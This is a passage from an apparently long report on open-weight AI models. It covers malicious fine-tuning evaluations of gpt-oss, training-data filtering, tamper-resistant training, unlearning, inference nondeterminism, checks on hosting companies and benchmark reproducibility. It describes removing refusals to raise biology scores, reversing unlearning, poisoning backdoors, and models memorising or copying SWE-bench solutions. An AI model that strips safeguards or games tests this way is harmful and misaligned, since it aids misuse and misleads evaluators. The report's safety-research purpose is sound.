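| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols that experts had used | Worse | Clearly better |

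The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on the long answers but worse at finding and fixing errors in protocols. In four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and they stayed below those of o3. None of the models completed an attack in any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in how the models worked through tasks, such as spending too long on slow commands or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws,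 but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk from release to be small. Their comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss, because the others were not fine-tuned and could have scored higher if they had been. But they used little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that an attacker might get much of it for far less than a million dollars.

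### An outside review of OpenAI's test

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI had limited to changes it could make in 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent recommendations. One of these five was to check the test of errors in published protocols more carefully. That test mattered because it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

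OpenAI only partly followed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them or explain its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI trained and tested the model, but cannot check whether its scores justify the "below High" rating. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It says it removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

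### Larger models and repeated releases

In a March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues said they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Larger models probably need these tests more. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. The gpt-oss results can't be applied to GLM-5.2 or its successors, which are much better at hacking. A model that fails because it manages its time badly may become dangerous once its developer improves its general skills, even without special training in hacking.

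A series of releases can also become dangerous even if each looks acceptable compared with the last. Suppose each new model adds two points on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Every developer can truthfully claim its model adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds, and Tse and colleagues cite the same concern from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

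### Filtering hazardous material from the training data

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge that it never learned. Developers filter training data for this reason, and filtering has been the most durable safeguard so far. But it has to happen before training, so a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and then has to start again.

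Casper and colleagues discuss *Deep Ignorance* (2025) more than any other study. It is by O'Brien, Casper and others, several of whom worked on both papers. Before training, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats and resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps (adjustments of the weights) meant to teach them the missing material. Tse and colleagues cite this study and two others for the finding that filtered models resist such fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to make safe after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

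Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker might complete thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and nobody has established how much of an obstacle this is. Filtering may stop most people if the text is hard to find, but the protection largely disappears once someone shares the text or a model already trained on it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They answered questions about biological threats effectively when the researchers put a text containing the answer into the prompt, such as a textbook or scientific paper. This is a serious gap now that models can search the web. A model without background knowledge may search less well, as people outside a field often do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

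OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction that performed about equally on general tests. They removed refusals from both, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two models were developed separately and differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reduction. But halving the data may have been too little, since a few passages may be enough for a model to learn a topic, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly everything relevant. Casper and colleagues conclude that the result may depend on details of the filter, which developers often leave out of their documentation.

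### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filters protect more durably when they remove a whole field of science or engineering. Filters work less well against general tendencies such as rudeness, or against narrow topics within a field the model is otherwise trained on.

Helping someone build a biological weapon depends heavily on specific facts and practical laboratory knowledge that a model can't easily infer. A developer can remove much of this material from the training data. The resulting model is less useful to biologists, but it still writes good emails and software, so most customers won't notice the change.

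Hacking depends much more on skills that legitimate users want. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand code, try things out and work through a long task. A defender needs to find the same flaw to fix it. Deleting every exploit from the training data would leave most of these skills in place, and deleting enough ordinary programming text to remove them would ruin the model as a coding assistant. The gpt-oss results also fit this explanation, since the fine-tuned model's main weakness was its general ability to carry out long tasks. Casper and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether filtering can work for skills so closely tied to useful ones.

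### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can also try to make a finished model harder to modify through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later harmful fine-tuning slow or damaging to the model's other abilities. One way is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack stops working.

Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the same defences do much worse when other researchers attack them. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence in such outside tests lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many defences fail within dozens. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

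One reason for the difference is that a defence can work well against the attacks its designers used in training but fail against others. An attacker can change the data, the settings or the whole method, and researchers cannot test every combination. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without a list of the attacks its developers and independent testers tried. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this research promising but says robust protection has been hard to achieve.

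### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. It is attractive because a developer can apply it without repeating the training, and the model may then fail questions about the removed subject just as a model trained on filtered data would.

Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it, and that researchers have recovered it from models treated with leading methods after a little further training, in one case on as few as ten unrelated examples. Bengio and colleagues put the number needed to reverse unlearning at fewer than 100. A model can hardly learn a whole field from ten unrelated examples, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. A good test score after unlearning is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to publish.

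Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, some unlearning methods made models less able to do so, but this protection failed once someone tampered with the weights. A developer can make misuse harder by combining filtering with unlearning, but Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that stops an attacker who both modifies the model and gives it the missing information.

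Researchers have also proposed training a model on false information about dangerous procedures, although the false information may not carry over to new contexts and the training can affect the model's other knowledge. Another proposal is to confine a dangerous subject to separate parts of the model during training and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have so far shown this to work only at small scale.

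### Harm without malice

An organisation can make an open-weight model less safe without meaning to. Suppose a small clinic fine-tunes one on its appointment records to answer patients' messages. The records contain nothing harmful, but the model may still become more willing to answer dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets weakened models' safety training. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss the change. The clinic would probably test whether the model gets appointments right and have no reason to ask it about drug overdoses.

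Bengio and colleagues describe a stranger side effect of fine-tuning, in which models that researchers had trained to write insecure computer code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Legitimate work can also produce a dangerous model directly. METR notes that OpenAI's study did not cover the case of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its research and publishes the new weights. Such a company might intend no harm but have better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

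Flaws in the original model also spread to the versions people build from it. If the original is biased or easy to trick, a hundred products based on it may fail in the same way. Some flaws may be deliberate. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Someone could also introduce a backdoor at any company that modifies and republishes a model.

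The people running these products would usually welcome a fix, unlike someone who misuses M on purpose. But a company that fine-tuned M would lose its changes if it just switched to M 1.1. To keep them, it has to fine-tune the new version and test it again, which it can do only if it has heard about the flaw and still has the data. Its customers may not know that the product was built on M. Tse and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition, say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Responsibility is at least as hard to assign when the modification was well meant and the flaw came from a developer several versions back.

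## Inference software: whether the same weights give the same output

Two laboratories can download M's weights, confirm that the hashes match, run the model unchanged and still get different answers to the same question. Differences in inference software, settings or hardware cause this. Some change only the wording of an answer, but others can stop a model from working properly.

### From a question to an answer

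Suppose both laboratories send M one of the 500 test questions. The software inserts the question into a chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The tokeniser then turns the text into tokens, each with its own number. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the sampling step uses the scores to choose one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

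The main sampling setting is the temperature, T. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T), so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Many developers also set "top-p". A top-p of 0.95 limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of the complaints about odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, one of the Chinese company's Kimi models. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for the model's thinking mode on its own API, but it can't do this for people who run the weights themselves.

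A mistake in the chat template can do more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source inference engine. He used Moonshot's set of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to make a tool call (an instruction to outside software, such as a search engine). Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid calls, while vLLM produced 218. This was mainly because vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. After Moonshot corrected the template, the same model on vLLM made 1,007 valid calls.

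Many of the remaining errors came from the model trying to use tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, and also corrects the format of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. The vLLM set-up had neither feature, so people who downloaded K2 had a somewhat different system from Moonshot's customers.

### Why the order of addition matters

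Even with the same template and settings, the two laboratories may compute slightly different scores. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, gives this example:

- (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
- 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for 10^20, so it disappears. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. Order also matters with less extreme numbers. The company added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

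Language models are especially prone to this because they usually run at low precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 1.00012 is rounded to exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 preserves the difference but uses twice the memory. Each of a model's scores depends on many additions, and their order can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version.

Usually this makes no visible difference because one token is much more probable than the others. But sometimes two are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two runs of a model that were identical up to a certain token. For the next token, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. From then on the model was continuing two different texts, so its reasoning and its answer could also differ.

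### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice between tokens, but the rounding differences remain. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

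Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to the chip's parallel processes, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the main cause in language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result. The company attributes the differences mainly to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The server's kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) divide up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so the same question can get a different answer when the server is busier.

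Batch-invariant kernels always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel combining 1,000 stored values might split them into four groups of 250, then use a different number of groups when the load changes. A batch-invariant kernel always makes groups of 256, with the remaining 232 values in the last group. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

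Batch-invariant kernels make the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. The company had not tried hard to make it faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, another open-source engine, later the same month. But batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical answers only on the same hardware and software version, so two laboratories with different chips may still get different answers.

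### How much scores change

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this matters for test scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts (two and four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across the set-ups at BF16 precision for two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and MATH500 (500 questions). The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

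| Model | AIME accuracy (points) | MATH500 accuracy (points) | AIME answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 |

At FP32, the AIME scores did not vary and the MATH500 scores varied by at most about 0.2 points. Reasoning models were less stable because a longer answer has more places where two tokens can be almost equally likely.

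The 9-point figure amounts to only about three answers on a test of 30 questions. M's test has 500 questions, so the MATH500 column is a better guide. If each laboratory's score has a standard deviation of 1 to 1.6 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 2.3 points. A checker who uses the same harness and gets 68% on the company's original 500 questions therefore has little reason to doubt the company's score of 70%. Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion weights, which may behave differently.

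Identical answers are much harder to get than similar scores. The first model in the table gave answers that diverged somewhere on over 90% of the MATH500 questions at BF16, compared with 2.2% at FP32. Yet its accuracy varied by only one point, because a model can word its reasoning differently and still reach the same result.

Running everything at FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores weights at 16 bits but calculates at 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. For testers who can run several attempts per question, they recommend sampling at a non-zero temperature and reporting the average accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. Going from 16 to 64 attempts per AIME question reduced the first model's BF16 variation from 1.7 to 0.4 points.

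An overall score can hide differences between runs. M could get 350 questions right in each laboratory, but a different set of 350. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines this problem by varying precision, chip type and batch size for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens together instead of writing one after another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities on three Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing answers, because probabilities can shift without changing the answer.

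### Testing a hosting company

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies because they can't run the models themselves. A host may compress the weights to save money, or make a mistake. Customers can check for this by comparing the host's answers with those from a reference copy of the published weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the host, and the same number from the reference copy. For each prompt, she measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. She then calculates:

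D = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two host answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a host answer)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester repeatedly draws both sets from the reference copy. In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected compression and other alterations about 77% of the time.

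Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (individual models offered by a host) from nine companies in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints were supposed to serve one of four Llama models, but the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

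These results are two years old, and hosts change their systems often. A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a more precise method that uses the seed, a number from which the software computes its random choices. vLLM adds a random number g to each token's score s and picks the token with the highest value of s + T × g, where T is the temperature setting. A tester with the weights and the same seed can calculate these values for the host's answer and measure how far the value of each host token falls below that of the token her own copy would have picked.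 When both sides run the model properly, the gap is usually zero, since over 98% of tokens match exactly.

With 300 tokens, this method detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens, and for one model on mixed hardware the basic version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the outputs of two legitimate inference engines could differ by about as much as a mild form of compression would change them. Testers therefore have to decide how much difference they will accept.

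The host also has to let customers set the seed and tell them how it samples tokens. Neither is necessary at temperature zero, because the tester can check whether each token had the highest score. A dishonest host could evade this check by running the model it claims to run only for temperature-zero requests.

Developers have started testing hosts too. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether it makes tool calls on the same ones as Moonshot's own API. The score reflects both missed and unnecessary calls. Because of sampling, the official API scored only about 84% when compared with itself on one version of K2, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025 two hosts fell below it, Groq with 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%. The repaired vLLM set-up scored 83.6%, about the same as the official API, but 24% of its tool calls were still invalid.

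Moonshot's test compares hosts with Moonshot's own API rather than with the published weights. A host can therefore run K2 exactly as released and still score lower because the host has no Enforcer. Moonshot's newer test adds image, mathematics and coding tasks and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so few ordinary customers will run it.

### Closed models have no reference copy

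Customers of a closed model can't compare its answers with output from published weights. Zingg and colleagues list the checks these customers can run using only the model's outputs, such as repeating benchmarks and looking for patterns characteristic of a particular model.

The official API can serve as a reference for checking resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to check "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to closed models. Answers from one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official ones on both a mathematics test and a science test. A reseller that passes may still be cheating on other prompts, and the comparison can't reveal a fault in the official service.

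Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic can test its service against its own weights, but its customers can't. In theory, a company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. One such system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

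### What to publish

A developer or host who wants others to get the same results should publish the following alongside the hash of the weights.

| Information | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Inference engine, version and any modifications | How the software divides up calculations and reads tool calls |
| Exact version of the tokeniser and chat template | What text the model actually receives |
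| Precision of the weights, the calculations and stored intermediate values | The size of rounding errors |
| Type and number of chips, batch size, and whether the kernels are batch-invariant | The order of additions |
| Temperature, top-p and similar limits, seed, maximum answer length and number of attempts | Which tokens the software picks and how far scores vary |
| Any step that rewrites requests or restricts answers | Differences such as those caused by Moonshot's Enforcer |
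| A few sample requests with the token numbers that went in and came out | Where two set-ups begin to differ |

Someone re-running M needs all of this. The hardware details matter less for replicating its score if the tester averages over enough attempts. Moonshot already publishes part of the list, including a recommended configuration for benchmarks, which it tells testers to use in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. According to vLLM (2026), selected partners tested the inference code for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, before Moonshot released the weights, which gave them a chance to find template errors before the public did.

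Publishing these details adds very little risk. They contain no dangerous knowledge and are of little use to anyone without the weights. They make a downloaded model easier to run well, including for someone who wants to misuse it, but that person can already use vLLM or SGLang and find workable settings by trial and error. A host may have a commercial reason to keep its fastest kernels secret, but it can still tell customers which precision and sampling settings it uses.

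## Evaluation materials: tests, harnesses, graders and run records

Two laboratories can use the same inference settings, get identical answers from M to the 500 questions, and still get different scores, because a score also depends on how they mark the answers and handle failed runs. If their prompts or harnesses differ, M's answers will differ too.

### How 500 answers become a score of 70%

A test question, such as a chemistry problem with four possible answers, begins as a line in a data file. The harness turns it into a prompt by adding instructions, a required answer format and perhaps a few solved examples. It then runs the model, which may write a single reply or may take hundreds of steps on an agentic test, where it uses tools to complete a task. A grader marks the result, perhaps by looking for the letter "C" in the reply, running a program the model has written, or asking another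 model to judge. Finally, the harness averages the marks.

Some runs fail, and the company has to decide how to score them. Suppose a server timed out on 20 of M's 500 questions, and M got 350 of the other 480 right. The company can count the failures as wrong answers and report 70%, or leave them out and report 72.9%. It can also rerun the failed questions until they finish, which would probably give a score between the two if the hardest questions are the ones that time out. All three rules are defensible, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one the company used.

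| Step | What the tester decides | What an outsider needs to obtain the score again |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Version of the test, and which part of it | The questions and answer key, or new questions of the same kind |
| Prompt | Instructions, examples, answer format | The exact text the model received |
| Harness | Tools, memory, limits on time and steps | The code, with its version and settings |
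| Run | Model version, sampling settings, number of attempts | The same details, and ideally a record of every attempt |
| Grader | How to find and mark the answer | The grading code, or the judge model and its prompt |
| Failed runs | Whether to count, drop or repeat them | The rule, and the number of failures of each kind |
| Average | Weight of each part, best attempt or mean | The formula and the mark for each question |

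M's score has a standard error of about 2 points, so its 95% margin is about 4 points either way (1.96 times the standard error), or roughly 66% to 74%. This margin comes from the choice of questions, so it doesn't apply when someone marks the same 500 answers again under a different rule. Even a one-point change then comes entirely from the rule.

### The same outputs under different rules

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 widely used repositories for testing and training models. They found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped rollouts beside the headline score. (A rollout is one complete run of a model at a task.) In 31 cases the software dropped failures without any visible count, in 11 it silently mixed them into the score, and in nine it logged them elsewhere. The cases add up to 51 because one repository handles two groups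 of tests differently. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category rather than at random, so the counts describe well-known tools, not all evaluation software.

They also documented 37 discrepancies in which two codebases or conventions gave different success rates, costs or timings for comparable evidence. The best-known one is several years old and involves LLaMA-65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The same weights scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 with another popular harness. The 14.9-point difference, nearly four times the margin for M's test, came from how the prompts were worded and how each program extracted the answer.

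In a further experiment, Masters and colleagues took outputs that other researchers had already published and changed only the rule for scoring them.

| Test | Rules compared | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Independent versions of the scoring code | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Independent versions of the scoring code | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or an AI judge | 4.2 |
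| τ-bench (helping a user with the aid of tools) | Final state of the database or the tool calls made | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Above-median result or gold medal | 20.9 |

The largest gap was on MLE-Bench, where the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if an above-median result was enough and 13.3% if only a gold medal counted. A large gap is expected there because the two standards are so different. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because both graders are supposed to measure whether the agent did its job, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

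Rules for scoring missing submissions can also distort a comparison. Two agent programs, SWE-agent and Agentless, both used GPT-4o to try to fix 500 software bugs. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of them and Agentless for four. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures, but by 13.3 when the scorer ignored them.

Scores on tests with one short answer hardly changed in this experiment, which is reassuring for a test like M's. But Masters and colleagues held the outputs fixed, so the prompt could not affect the scores. The LLaMA example shows that the prompt can matter a lot, even on a multiple-choice test.

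### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, officially scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and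 its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount.

In September 2026 the foundation tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

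| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing across harnesses adds another 37 points, mostly because of the harness.

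The right harness depends on what the tester wants to learn. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features, and now reports both. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings in its products, which makes sense for customers who will use those settings. Even a common harness isn't completely neutral, since OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and other developers' models may depend less on keeping theirs.

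The foundation's testing software is open source, so outsiders can inspect it. In the Standard harness, Astra's notes are readable, and the foundation could see that the model had developed its own algebraic shorthand for the games. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter, but the record is less complete because the adapter passes along reasoning that the foundation cannot read.

### Public tests and their faults

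SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen. The problems, the tests and the original human fixes are all public.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

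If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score on the full set would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so much of the gap between that and 100% may have been impossible to close fairly.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its private reasoning on one of them, it recalled details from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. A search of the training data could also find questions that the models were trained on but can't reproduce.

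Anyone could have found the faulty tests, but OpenAI's audit appeared 18 months after the problems were published. Outsiders can check a published test, but they may not have the money to pay six engineers per problem. Only OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's private reasoning. It also has an interest in the result, since faulty tests are a convenient explanation for a model's failures. But because the problems are public, a sceptic can look up `get_annotation` and decide whether OpenAI's complaint is fair.

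OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with 731 public tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). A model could still score 80.3% because some broken tasks can be passed. Some tests are so lenient that they accept an incomplete fix, and a model may guess or remember the detail that a strict test requires.

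Others had already found problems. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who audited the whole set says they judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable and reported this to the project but got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. The score alone could not have revealed the copying, because a copied fix passes the tests like any other.

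### Secret tests and who can correct them

FrontierMath is a set of 338 very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, which has published only 12 of them. Leaving the rest unpublished makes it much harder for them to get into training data, but it also gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, then reviewed a random sample a second time and found errors in about one in 20. That estimate was far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of them. These percentages may not cover the same kinds of error, but outsiders could not have discovered from the published scores that anything was seriously wrong.

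One outside company, OpenAI, did have access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI holds back. OpenAI, whose own models take the test, was therefore better placed to find errors than anyone except Epoch AI. Its rivals could not study the questions in the same way, and the public could not check whether that mattered.

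The 50 withheld problems are a partial safeguard, because a model that had learned from the other 250 should do worse on them, but they can reveal only a large advantage. For a model with a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points on 50 problems and 2.9 on 250, so the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The comparison would probably not show whether a developer had gained ten points from seeing the questions.

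Keeping a test secret also depends on how the tester runs the model. To test a closed model, she normally has to send every question to the developer's servers, although she can keep the correct answers to herself. With an open-weight model, she can run the whole test on her own computers.

Keeping an important test completely secret is hard to justify if only its maker can check it for mistakes. But if the test is meant to last, publishing all of it is also a poor choice, since even a developer acting in good faith may accidentally collect the answers while gathering training data from the web.

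### Compromises between public and secret

A test-maker can publish some questions and hold back the rest. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public demonstration games, which let anyone see what the test is like and try out a harness. OpenAI used public games to show that its two settings mattered, without access to the hidden ones. Testing on the hidden games then shows whether an improvement carries over, but the two sets need to be similar in difficulty. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially with the foundation's harness, and a gap like that may mean only that the public games are easier.

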